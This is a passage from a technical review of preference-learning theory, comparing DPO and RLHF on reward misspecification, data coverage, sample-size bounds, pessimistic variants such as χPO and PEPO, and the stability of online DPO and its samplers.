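During training, online DPO collects new comparisons between responses from the current policy. Shi and colleagues show why this could help a model that cannot express the true reward. The gradient of the RLHF objective is proportional to the negative gradient of a squared error in reward gaps, averaged over pairs from the current policy. Sampling from that policy therefore directs the model's limited capacity towards responses it is likely to generate.

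DPO instead measures errors with a logistic loss, which flattens out for large gaps. The PILAF sampler compensates for much of the difference by using both the current and the reference policy to choose response pairs, but the remaining error can be large when the model fits the true reward poorly. Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy is too small, online DPO with PILAF can end up no better than ordinary DPO.

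In the example with two good responses, online DPO gets stuck at the reference policy, where it starts, because the pushes towards the two responses cancel exactly. But for β below about 0.3 this balance is unstable, so a small random imbalance between the two responses would grow. Real training always involves some randomness, so online DPO would probably escape.

### Why policies may be harder to fit than rewards

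RLHF's advantage depends on a reward model being able to express the true reward when a policy can't express π*. Shi and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation for language models of equal size. A reward model scores a finished response. The optimal policy has to choose each token according to

π*(token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) · exp(q*/β),

where q* is β times the log of the average of exp(r*/β) over all the ways the reference policy might complete the response after that token.

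For example, suppose a correct answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and β = 0.1. The reference policy reaches the correct answer 10% of the time after one opening token and 1% of the time after another. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first opening against the second by about 10. To do so, it has to predict the success rate of each opening before generating anything else, while the reward model only has to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

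Extra parameters may not remove this difficulty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to cases where a simple verifier accepts or rejects each response, yet no autoregressive model can match the reference policy restricted to accepted responses. This restricted policy is the limit of π* as β approaches zero. It is well defined mathematically, so the obstacle is presumably computing its probabilities one token at a time.

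### How much this matters for large models

Models cannot express the vast majority of conceivable reward functions, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token responses and models have far fewer parameters than that. But human preferences are far from arbitrary, and a model only needs to come close to them on responses that people might see.

Yang and colleagues expect the gap to be small for networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data, but do not measure it. The expectation is reasonable because they define the gap only over pairs in the dataset. If a model's gradient differences on those pairs are linearly independent, it can fit any margins on them, to first order, so it does not have to fit one pair worse to fit another better, as it must with three pairs and one parameter. Misspecification would instead appear in the implicit rewards of responses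 outside the dataset, where it is hard to distinguish from a lack of data.

Experiments with deliberately restricted models come closest to testing the theory. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, and took the true rewards from a separate reward model. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output head of RLHF's reward model, DPO did better. Both results match the theory. However, RLHF had the true reward in the first test and a reward model trained on a finite dataset in the second, so the tests differed in the quality of RLHF's reward information as well as in model capacity.

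Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of each model they trained, from all the layers down to a small adapter in the last one. They report that AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO at the lowest capacities, as one would expect if its advantage came from a shortage of parameters. Yet even the smallest adapter had tens of thousands of parameters, compared with about 1,500 training prompts from RewardBench 2. AuxDPO's lead with full fine-tuning also hardly depended on model size. For models trained on RewardBench 2 itself, the lead was 10.2 points with 0.6 billion parameters and 10.7 with 8 billion.

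Direct measurements of misspecification in large models are hard to find. One approach would be to train on increasing numbers of comparisons labelled by a known reward model, so that the lowest possible expected loss is known. If the loss on new comparisons levelled off above that minimum, and longer training did not lower it, the gap would estimate how much of the reward the policy cannot express.

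## Data coverage and sample size

A model that can express the true reward still has to learn it from the comparisons in the dataset. The DPO loss does not determine the probability of any response that is missing from those comparisons.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Raters compare only the first two and prefer the first by 3 to 1. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the margin is log 3, so the model must make the first response 3 × 0.5/0.4 = 3.75 times as likely as the second. Very different policies meet this condition. The last column of the table shows the third response's implicit reward minus the second's.

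| Policy | First | Second | Third | Loss | KL from reference | Third minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly the first response | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.562 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Mostly the third response | 0.0075 | 0.002 | 0.9905 | 0.562 | 2.23 | 7.6 |
| Free logits, trained from the reference | 0.724 | 0.193 | 0.084 | 0.562 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

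Every policy with the minimum loss is the RLHF optimum for some reward assigned to the third response. The policy that mostly gives the first response is optimal if the third is exactly as good as the second, while the policy that almost always gives the third is optimal if raters would prefer it to the second about 99.95% of the time. The data are consistent with either assumption about the third response.

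The reference policy produces the third response 10% of the time, so a small dataset of ten pairs sampled from this policy has a 12% chance of not including that response.

Gradient descent on free logits gives the sensible result in the last row, which amounts to treating the third response as halfway between the other two. It may not give that result when parameters are shared, as in the bag-of-words example from Fisch and colleagues.

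### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well data from the reference policy cover another policy π by

C(π) = E[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

For one prompt, this equals Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y). It is 1 for the reference policy, 1.25 for the policy that mostly gives the first response, and 9.8 for the policy that mostly gives the third.

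The coefficient limits how far errors can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Suppose the learned reward gaps have a root-mean-square error of e on pairs from the reference policy. If one response in each pair comes from π instead, the average absolute error is at most e·√C(π), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When e is 0.1, this bound is 0.11 for the first of these policies and 0.31 for the second.

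A guarantee based on single-policy coverage depends only on C for a comparator, which is a policy the trained one is compared with. With enough data, the trained policy is then nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. A guarantee based on all-policy coverage depends on the largest C of any policy the model can express, including bad ones. In the example, the largest C is 10, for the policy that always gives the third response.

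The difference is enormous for language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of 10^−500 or less under the reference policy. If the model could learn to give only that response, the all-policy coefficient would be at least 10^500.

### Offline DPO and on-policy KL control

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO needs a stronger coverage condition than RLHF. Both conditions limit the largest value of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In their analysis, DPO needs this limit for every policy, while RLHF needs it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

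Their counterexample has a reference policy that produces only two of three responses. Suppose β = 0.1 and DPO's implicit rewards for those two are each 0.01 too low. The model then gives each of them about 90% of its optimal probability, and the remaining 10% goes to the third response. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite. The RLHF objective is therefore minus infinity, even though the implicit reward is off by only 0.01 on every response the reference policy produces.

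RLHF avoids this outcome if developers keep the learned reward between −R and R, for example by clipping it. Maximising a bounded reward minus a KL penalty, measured on the policy's own samples, keeps the KL divergence below 2R/β. When the mean squared error of the learned reward is ε, the shortfall from the optimum is at most of order

C_all·√ε for DPO and C_KL·√ε for RLHF,

where C_KL is the largest ratio among policies within that KL limit. C_KL is never larger than C_all, but it can still be huge. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which allows a ratio of e^20, or about 485 million.

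The counterexample shows only that a bad policy exists among those with accurate implicit rewards, and DPO may never produce that policy. If training starts from the reference policy and adjusts each response's logit independently, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Softmax language models also give every response some probability, so coverage can be extremely poor but never fails completely.

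Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also fails on this example if its reward model can assign the third response an unlimited reward. The separation therefore depends on both bounded rewards and an on-policy KL penalty. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if it excluded every policy beyond the KL limit.

Song and colleagues simulated DPO with 500 responses, each with its own parameter, and trained on comparisons among 250 of them. The average probability of the other 250 rose. This is doubtful evidence of the problem, because plain gradient descent on softmax logits from a uniform start cannot produce such a rise. Each step adds to one logit what it subtracts from another, so the total weight of the compared responses cannot shrink. The policy formula they print for a related simulation leaves out the exponential, and using that formula here could have caused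 the rise.

Shared features can also make up for missing comparisons. Song and colleagues give three responses the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), with a reward that is linear in the features. Comparing the first two determines the reward gap between the second and third, because the features change by the same amount. DPO can then correctly favour a third response that no rater saw. (The printed reward weights make the first response the best, so they need reversing for the example to work.)

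Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds an on-policy KL penalty to DPO. It generates new responses during training but needs no labels for them. On Reddit summarisation with Pythia-1.4B, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. With Pythia-2.8B, the divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Online reinforcement learning still had higher win rates, so controlling KL does not explain all of its advantage.

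### Sample-size bounds for log-linear policies

With log-linear policies, DPO is exactly logistic regression, and theorists can calculate how many comparisons it needs. Nika and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward relative to the best policy. Leaving out constants and small correction terms, they obtain

RLHF: D + Λ_R·√(d_R/n), and DPO: D + Λ_P·d_P/(βn).

Here n is the number of comparisons, and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. D is the term due to the KL penalty and is at most of order β. The coverage factor Λ is large when the paired responses hardly differ in some direction of feature space.

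Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, derive a different bound for DPO. With clean labels, the shortfall relative to the KL-regularised optimum is at most of order

B·√κ·(2 + e^(βB) + e^(−βB))·√(d/n),

where B limits the length of the policy's parameter vector. The factor κ compares the spread of feature differences under a policy with their spread in the data, taking the worst direction and the worst policy in the class.

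| Quantity | RLHF (Nika and colleagues) | DPO (Nika and colleagues) | DPO (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, n | 1/√n | 1/n at fixed β | 1/√n |
| Dimension | √d_R | d_P | √d |
| β | Only through D | 1/β, plus D | 1/β for a fixed reward range |
| Coverage | Λ_R | Λ_P | √κ, over all policies |

In the bound from Nika and colleagues, a smaller β reduces the KL penalty term but increases the estimation error. The best β is of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO a total error of the same order. This error depends on n in the same way as RLHF's.

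If the reward model and policy use the same features, RLHF and DPO fit the same logistic regression and end at the same policy. Shi and colleagues accordingly find no difference in sample complexity in this setting. The bounds from Nika and colleagues, however, seem to favour RLHF for small datasets and DPO for large ones. With 100 features, β = 0.1 and the other factors set to 1, the estimation term at 1,000 comparisons is 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. At 100,000 comparisons, it is 0.03 for RLHF and 0.01 for DPO. When the features are the same, this apparent crossover comes from two different bounds on one policy, although Nika and colleagues present both as tight. The methods can differ when the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

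The exponential factor in the bound from Zhou and colleagues grows with the range of rewards. When one response is far better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so the labels contain little information about how much better it is. Raising βB from 1 to 5 increases the factor from 5 to 150, which alone multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 870. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that adding accurate ratings of how much better the preferred response is can remove this exponential dependence.

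Zhou and colleagues also allow for noisy labels. If raters protect their privacy by randomly reversing 27% of labels, DPO needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons for the same bound. If an adversary changes a fraction α of the labels, the bound gains a term proportional to √α that more data cannot remove. This term is about twice as large if the adversary acts after the random reversal instead of before it.

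### When only a few features matter

Shi and colleagues looked for a finite-sample difference between RLHF and DPO that does not depend on misspecification. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the optimal policy's choice of first token also depends on the value of the likely second tokens, so the policy's parameters generally depend on all d features.

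The table gives their bounds, without constants, on the mean squared error in the estimated reward gaps, and each bound's value for d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million comparisons.

| Method | Bound on mean squared error in reward gaps | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, searching all sets of k features | k·log d/n | 0.00007 |
| Reward model, with an efficient ℓ1 penalty | √(k·log d/n) | 0.008 |
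| DPO, upper bound | d/n | 0.001 |
| DPO, lower bound once n reaches the order of d² | d/n | 0.001 |

The first method needs far fewer comparisons than DPO, but it searches every set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. The bound for the efficient method is weaker than DPO's upper bound here. It falls below DPO's lower bound only when n is less than about d²/(k·log d), where the lower bound does not apply. The separation from DPO is therefore proved only for the impractical method.

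The separation in final policy quality also covers a limited range of sample sizes. RLHF's shortfall is at most of order √(k·d·log d/n), and DPO's is at least of order d²/n. In the example, these bounds separate the methods only between about 1 million and 14 million comparisons.

Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset. The explicit reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, particularly with less data. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not test whether sparsity was the cause.

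### A stronger penalty for poor coverage

Other researchers have changed DPO to obtain guarantees that need only single-policy coverage. They use pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of favouring policies whose rewards look good even under unfavourable interpretations of the data.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in the DPO margin. With z = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the implicit reward becomes

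β·(z + log z) instead of β·log z,

and the method clips the resulting margin to a fixed range. The extra z comes from adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. Since C(π) equals one plus twice this divergence, the penalty acts directly on the coverage coefficient. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of order 1 + R/β, whereas a KL penalty alone allows e^(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 11 and about 22,000.

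The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference policy, a model class Π that contains the new optimum, and implicit reward gaps of at most V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall relative to any comparator with coverage C is at most of order

V·e^(2R)·√(C·ℓ/n) + β·C + V²·e^(4R)·ℓ/(βn), with ℓ = log(|Π|/δ).

The first term is estimation error, and the second is the bias from the penalty. The third comes from over-optimisation, where the policy exploits errors in the learned reward and its responses get worse. Choosing β to balance the last two terms leaves an error proportional to √(C/n), but the best β depends on C, which is unknown. Choosing β without using C gives an error proportional to C/√n.

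Huang and colleagues illustrate the penalty's effect with 10,000 pairs sampled from a reference policy. Half the time, the policy gives a decent response with reward 0.5, and almost all the rest of the time it gives a bad one with reward 0. It gives each of two other responses with probability 0.00005. One of these rare responses has reward 1 and the other 0, and the model class allows either to be the good one. There is a 13.5% chance that neither appears in the data, and training may then pick the one with reward 0.

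| Policy after picking the wrong rare response | β | Decent response | Wrong rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 50% | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 0.109 | 98% | 1% | 0.49 |
| DPO | 0.054 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 0.027 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.00 |
| χPO | 0.109 | 94% | 0.03% | 0.47 |
| χPO | 0.054 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.50 |
| χPO | 0.027 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.50 |

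DPO works well at β = 0.109 and fails completely at a quarter of that value, while χPO hardly changes. Setting β = 1/log n, as in the first DPO row, gives a shortfall of only about 1/√n, although Huang and colleagues describe DPO as having no good β in this example. They use a more complicated construction to rule out every β. Likelihood displacement also occurs in the last DPO row, where every response in the dataset loses probability.

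### The supervised term as pessimism

Adding a supervised loss to DPO can also implement pessimism. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) starts from a contest in which the policy maximises an objective and an adversary chooses the reward function r that minimises it:

η·( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r).

L(r) is the loss on the comparisons, so it penalises the adversary for choosing a reward that fits the data badly. The data barely constrain the rewards of poorly covered responses, so the adversary can make those rewards low with little increase in the loss. Subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy removes the arbitrary offset in r.

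The supervised term appears when the adversary moves first. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r makes E_π[r] − β·KL equal to β·log Z. Writing r as β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z then cancels log Z, as in the original DPO derivation, and leaves

−η·β·E_base[ log π_r(y|x) ] + L(r) + a constant.

The first term is a supervised loss on responses from the baseline. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the dataset, this is the supervised term developers already use to counter likelihood displacement.

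This algebra alone does not justify reversing the order of the contest. The existing single-policy guarantees assume that the class of policies is convex, an assumption that language models do not satisfy. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without convexity. The supervised term may still help in practice, but this theory does not show that it prevents over-optimisation in language models.

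### PEPO and disagreement between models

Both methods require knowing where the responses came from. χPO assumes they came from the reference policy, and the supervised method needs a baseline policy that the data cover well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with an ensemble method called PEPO.

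PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each, using the DPO loss with a shift that reduces the margin required for each pair. To generate text, it takes the lowest probability that any adapter assigns to each response, after a correction, and rescales these probabilities to sum to one.

The correction brings the members' implicit rewards to the same level by dividing out each member's average log-ratio on responses from the other subsets. Suppose two members have learned the two extreme policies from the first example, and the first two responses appear equally often in the data.

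| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.0075 | 0.002 | 0.9905 |
| Member 1, corrected | 0.866 | 0.231 | 0.058 |
| Member 2, corrected | 0.866 | 0.231 | 114.4 |
| Lowest value, rescaled | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The members agree on the two responses in the data, and the third response is assigned the lower of their values. Without the correction, the third response would still receive 84% of the probability.

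Taking the minimum helps only if at least one member gives a cautious estimate. If a response is missing from every subset, the training objective does not determine its probability, and members that share a starting point could all overrate it. It is unclear how the pessimism theorem handles that case.

The theorem covers finite sets of X prompts and A responses, with a separate probability for each response. Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most of order √(C·e^R·X·A²/n), where C now measures coverage by the unknown data distribution. Barla and colleagues compare this with the other guarantees in the same setting. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of g when C is unknown.

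| Method | Data distribution | Policy class | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Known | General | C²·e^(4R)·X·A/g² |
| DPO with a supervised term | Known, or covers a known baseline | Convex | C⁴·e^(4R)·X·A/g² |
| PEPO | Unknown | Finite table | C·e^R·X·A²/g² |

The printed term for χPO is e^(2R), but squaring its error bound gives e^(4R). PEPO's sample size depends less on coverage than χPO's does, and more on the number of possible responses. If the data are uniform over A responses and the comparator always gives the same one, the coverage coefficient C equals A, and both methods need a number of samples proportional to A³.

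The theorem also requires an ensemble of about 3.5 times log(X·A²/δ) members. With 10^500 possible responses, that is more than 8,000. The experiments used two or three, and most replaced the exact minimum over whole responses with a faster approximation at each token.

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, taking the best epoch for each method.

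| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's win rate also levelled off over several epochs, while DPO's rose and then fell. The result is stronger evidence that PEPO works than for the explanation of why it works. UltraFeedback's responses came from many other models, so the assumptions behind the two competing guarantees did not hold, but neither did PEPO's finite-table assumption. Combining several models could also help for reasons unrelated to coverage. A practical drawback is that PEPO produces an ensemble instead of a single model that developers can train further.

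### What developers can measure

If the comparisons came from the reference policy, developers can estimate C(π) for a trained model by sampling responses from it and averaging the probability ratio. This estimate is unreliable because rare samples with huge ratios can dominate the average. KL divergence is easier to estimate and gives a lower bound, since Jensen's inequality implies C(π) ≥ e^KL.

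The KL divergences that Song and colleagues measured therefore imply coverage coefficients, relative to the reference policy, of at least 3 × 10^19 for DPO on Pythia-1.4B and 6 × 10^11 for HyPO. With coefficients that large, a bound proportional to √(C/n) is useless for any realistic dataset. But these figures describe the trained models, and a single-policy guarantee depends on the coverage of a good comparator policy, which nobody has in advance. If a comparator's coefficient were 1.1 at each token and the tokens were independent, its coefficient over 100 tokens would still be about 14,000.

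Some responses in datasets such as UltraFeedback came from proprietary models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Developers therefore cannot calculate the ratio between a policy and the data distribution, even for a single response.

All-policy coverage cannot be computed in practice because it requires a maximum over every policy the model can express. The factor Λ can be computed for fixed features, but when a model has more parameters than the dataset has pairs, some directions in parameter space have no data. Λ then equals 1/√λ, where λ is a small constant the analyst adds to keep the calculation finite, so Λ no longer depends on the data.

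Model size also makes the χPO bound too loose to be informative. The policy class of an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter has a log|Π| of about 9 × 10^10. With 60,000 comparisons, √(log|Π|/n) is about 1,200 before the other factors are included, but the shortfall can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Developers can measure and clip the range of implicit rewards, V, on the responses they sample. They can also record how often PEPO's exact sampler rejects a draft response, which shows how much the ensemble members disagree on a prompt. Frequent rejection is a warning of poor coverage, but a low rejection rate does not establish good coverage, because the members may all make the same error.

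## How the source of the compared responses changes the outcome

Most of the guarantees so far treat the comparisons as fixed before training begins. Developers can instead collect new comparisons as the model changes. Online or iterative DPO repeats the same steps many times:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Ask a judge, usually a reward model or another language model, which response is better.
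3. Train on the new pairs with the DPO loss.
4. Return to the first step with the updated model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version of direct preference optimisation that samples several responses per prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. This version brings back the separate reward model.

Some developers keep the initial model as the loop's reference policy throughout, while others use each round's model as the reference for the next. Under Bradley–Terry preferences and exact optimisation, a fixed reference gives the RLHF optimum π* in every round. Updating the reference multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β) each round, so T rounds have the same effect as one round at β/T. If one round triples the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, five such rounds multiply that ratio by 243.

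*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that online DPO with a refreshed reference converges in a simple model where each prompt has one ideal numerical answer, the policy is a Gaussian, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the ideal. After t rounds, the policy's variance (initially σ₀²) and the distance between its mean and the ideal answer have both shrunk to β/(β + 2tσ₀²) of their initial values. With β = 0.1 and σ₀² = 1, 1.6% of each remains after three rounds. This is desirable when exactly one answer is right, but on an open-ended prompt the same process would eliminate every response except the highest-scoring one.

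### When the sampler changes the optimum

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out how the source of the responses enters the solution. Suppose both responses in each pair are independent samples from a distribution μ, and let P_ij be the probability that response i beats response j. At IPO's optimum, the implicit reward of response i is its average win rate against the sampled opponents, Σ μ_j·P_ij, plus a constant. At DPO's optimum, the implicit rewards r_i satisfy

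Σ_j μ_j · σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j μ_j · P_ij for every i.

DPO therefore predicts each response's average win rate correctly, but not necessarily the result of any particular comparison. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum doesn't depend on the distribution μ that the compared responses are drawn from, as long as μ covers all the responses, and it doesn't depend on uneven pair counts either. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any other preferences, the optimum does depend on μ.

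Most of their results concern IPO, but the ranking results also hold for DPO. The left side of the equation above increases with r_i, so under both methods, ranking responses by implicit reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

Suppose raters prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 90% of the time. If the sampler produces all three equally often, b has an average win rate of 0.60 and a has 0.57, so both methods rank b first, even though a majority prefers a to each of the others. Response a comes first only if c makes up less than a quarter of the samples, so an on-policy sampler that rarely produces c, the worst response, would correct the ranking.

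Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampler ranks the majority winner first for all preferences, but that whenever a majority winner exists, some sampler ranks it first. For some preferences, no sampler produces the full majority order, even though that order is consistent. Every sampler produces it if, within each set of three responses, no comparison is more one-sided than the one between the best and the worst.

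Sampling can also affect how concentrated the policy becomes. For three responses with Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 0 and −3, and with β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the best response against the middle one by 5.1 when all three are sampled equally. If the worst response makes up 2% of samples and the other two are equally common, the factor is 9.7. DPO's optimum is the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues give a weaker result for DPO when preferences violate Bradley–Terry. Making the sampler slightly more uniform, or slightly more likely to produce the worst response, lowers a weighted average of the reward gaps. They state it for all preferences, which contradicts their proof that sampling has no effect under Bradley–Terry. Their argument for the weaker result also drops an error term that is small only when the reward gaps are large.

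### Rounds that settle, cycle or collapse

For repeated rounds, Chen and colleagues introduce two settings between 0 and 1. The share λ of sampled responses comes from the current model, and the rest come from a fixed source. The exponent α controls how far the reference follows the current model, with

π_ref,t ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α).

Their β is the inverse of the usual DPO coefficient, so the conditions below are converted to the usual one.

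Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a. A policy that gives all three equal probability is a fixed point of the process, but the policy may circle around that point without settling. The table uses a cycle in which each response beats the next 75% of the time (a = 0.25) and a fixed reference (α = 0).

| | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed point is unstable if | α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1 | α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) > 1 |
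| With only on-policy data, unstable for β below | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| At β = 0.1, stable for an on-policy share below | 69% | 17% |

DPO is more sensitive because it works with log-odds, which change four times as fast as win probabilities near one half. If the reference follows the model completely (α = 1) and any of the data are on-policy, both methods are unstable at every β.

These thresholds assume that each round reaches its exact optimum. In the DPO example with β = 0.1 and only on-policy data, a linear analysis implies that the policy would settle if each round moved its log-probabilities less than about 6% of the way to that optimum. Short rounds may therefore prevent the cycling that the theory predicts for rounds that reach the optimum.

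Chen and colleagues also prove that repeated rounds converge from any starting point when updates are weak enough. For IPO, the condition is α + λ‖P − ½‖/(2β) < 1, where the norm is the largest singular value. In the 75% cycle with a fixed reference and only on-policy data, this requires β to exceed 0.22, while the true threshold is 0.14. The DPO condition is far stricter because it divides by the square of the smallest sampling probability. In the same example with 10% on-policy data, it requires β to be at least 4.4, although the fixed point is locally stable for any β above 0.06. The DPO condition is practically impossible to meet for language models, where most responses have tiny probabilities.

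When preferences have a strongly consistent order and α = 1, IPO and DPO both end with all their probability on the best response. With α below 1, the fixed part of the reference prevents complete collapse. Under Bradley–Terry, repeated rounds of DPO lead to the RLHF optimum with β replaced by β(1 − α), regardless of the on-policy share. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.9, for example, the policy ends up as concentrated as the RLHF optimum at β = 0.01.

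Simulations support much of this. Chen and colleagues took groups of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset that scores responses on five qualities, and turned score differences into win probabilities. They chose a quality at random for each pair, which can create cycles, but only 118 of the 7,497 groups were cyclic, and 4,924 had a strongly consistent order. On the cyclic groups, DPO oscillated more when β was smaller or the on-policy share was larger, but α had little effect. On the strongly consistent groups, a smaller β made the final policy much more concentrated, and more on-policy data made it slightly less concentrated.

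The simulations solved each round numerically and did not train any language models. They show how the equations behave for plausible win rates, but not how often online DPO cycles or collapses in practice.

### How coverage improves from round to round

Online sampling can also make later data more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study log-linear policies with a fixed reference. They assume that labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, that the model can express π*, and that responses from π* vary in every direction of feature space. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of π* by any policy whose parameters lie within distance r of those of π*. Then C(r) is at most e^(2r).

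If the current parameters are within r_k of the target, training on n new comparisons brings them to within

r_(k+1)² ≈ A · C(r_k)/n,

where A collects the other factors. A smaller error gives the next batch better coverage, which reduces the error again. An offline learner also gains from more comparisons, but they all come from the initial policy, so C stays at its starting value.

The values in the table come from this bound with C(r) = e^(2r), a starting error of 3 and A/n = 0.01. The offline learner trains on all its batches together, while the online learner trains only on the latest one.

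| Batches | Error bound, on-policy | Error bound, offline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The offline bound would take about 315 batches to fall as low as the on-policy bound does after five. The on-policy bound then levels off, though, and only larger batches can lower it further. With a third as many comparisons per batch, the error bound after the first update would be 3.5, which is higher than the starting error, and the improvement would never begin.

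Kim and colleagues prove that offline learning needs at least on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case to reach an error of ε, where R is the initial distance. On-policy DPO needs only about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R)·log(R/ε), ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that β is about 1/R. The separation they call exponential is only in the factor multiplying C(R), which is 1/ε² offline and log(R/ε) on-policy. For very small errors, both methods need comparisons in proportion to 1/ε², and on-policy DPO needs fewer by a factor of about C(R)/R². Both also need roughly C(R) comparisons to start learning, so on-policy sampling does not make up for extremely poor initial coverage.

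A hybrid sampler avoids the dependence on coverage. It draws half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make predictions accurate in every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough, each with about d·R²/ε² comparisons for d features. Constructing the fixed distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to each prompt, which is impractical for language models.

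Kim and colleagues tested ordinary on-policy DPO on Reddit summarisation with Pythia-1.4B, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The online model trained for five rounds, with new pairs in each, while the offline model trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. The online model improved far more, and the offline model stopped improving or got worse after its first epoch. But the online model received five times as many labelled pairs. Training the offline model on five batches from the initial model would have been a fairer comparison, because it would separate the benefit of better coverage from that of more data.

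In a second experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after one on-policy round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Three epochs of offline DPO reached 41.3%. The offline model scored slightly higher on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (57.2% against 55.5%).

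### Choosing pairs that teach more

Training speed depends on more than whether the sampler is on-policy. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, compared samplers for a policy with a separate logit for each response, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. When every pair is equally likely, the error in each reward gap after T steps is at most 0.588^T. They prove that mixing in pairs with a large reward difference makes convergence quadratic, so that each step roughly squares the error. If squaring involved no extra constant, reducing an error of 0.1 to below a millionth would take three steps instead of about 22.

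The reason is the shape of σ. An error in a reward gap z changes the predicted win probability by about σ′(z) times as much, so the gradient understates errors on pairs with large gaps. The mixed sampler compensates by weighting each pair by

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

The constant 2 comes from uniform sampling, and the exponentials come from drawing one response with a bias towards high rewards and the other towards low ones. With the right learning rate, the first-order errors then cancel completely. Since the true rewards are unknown, the practical version uses the model's implicit rewards instead.

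In this framework, Shi and colleagues treat both ordinary offline DPO and purely on-policy DPO as uniform sampling. The quadratic rate therefore comes from contrast within pairs, not from sampling the current model. It also disappears when gradients are noisy, where they prove only linear convergence down to the noise level. A practical version that mixes the logits of two models beat ordinary DPO by 7.4% on the Safe-RLHF safety dataset and by 5.4% on the Iterative-Prompt dataset.

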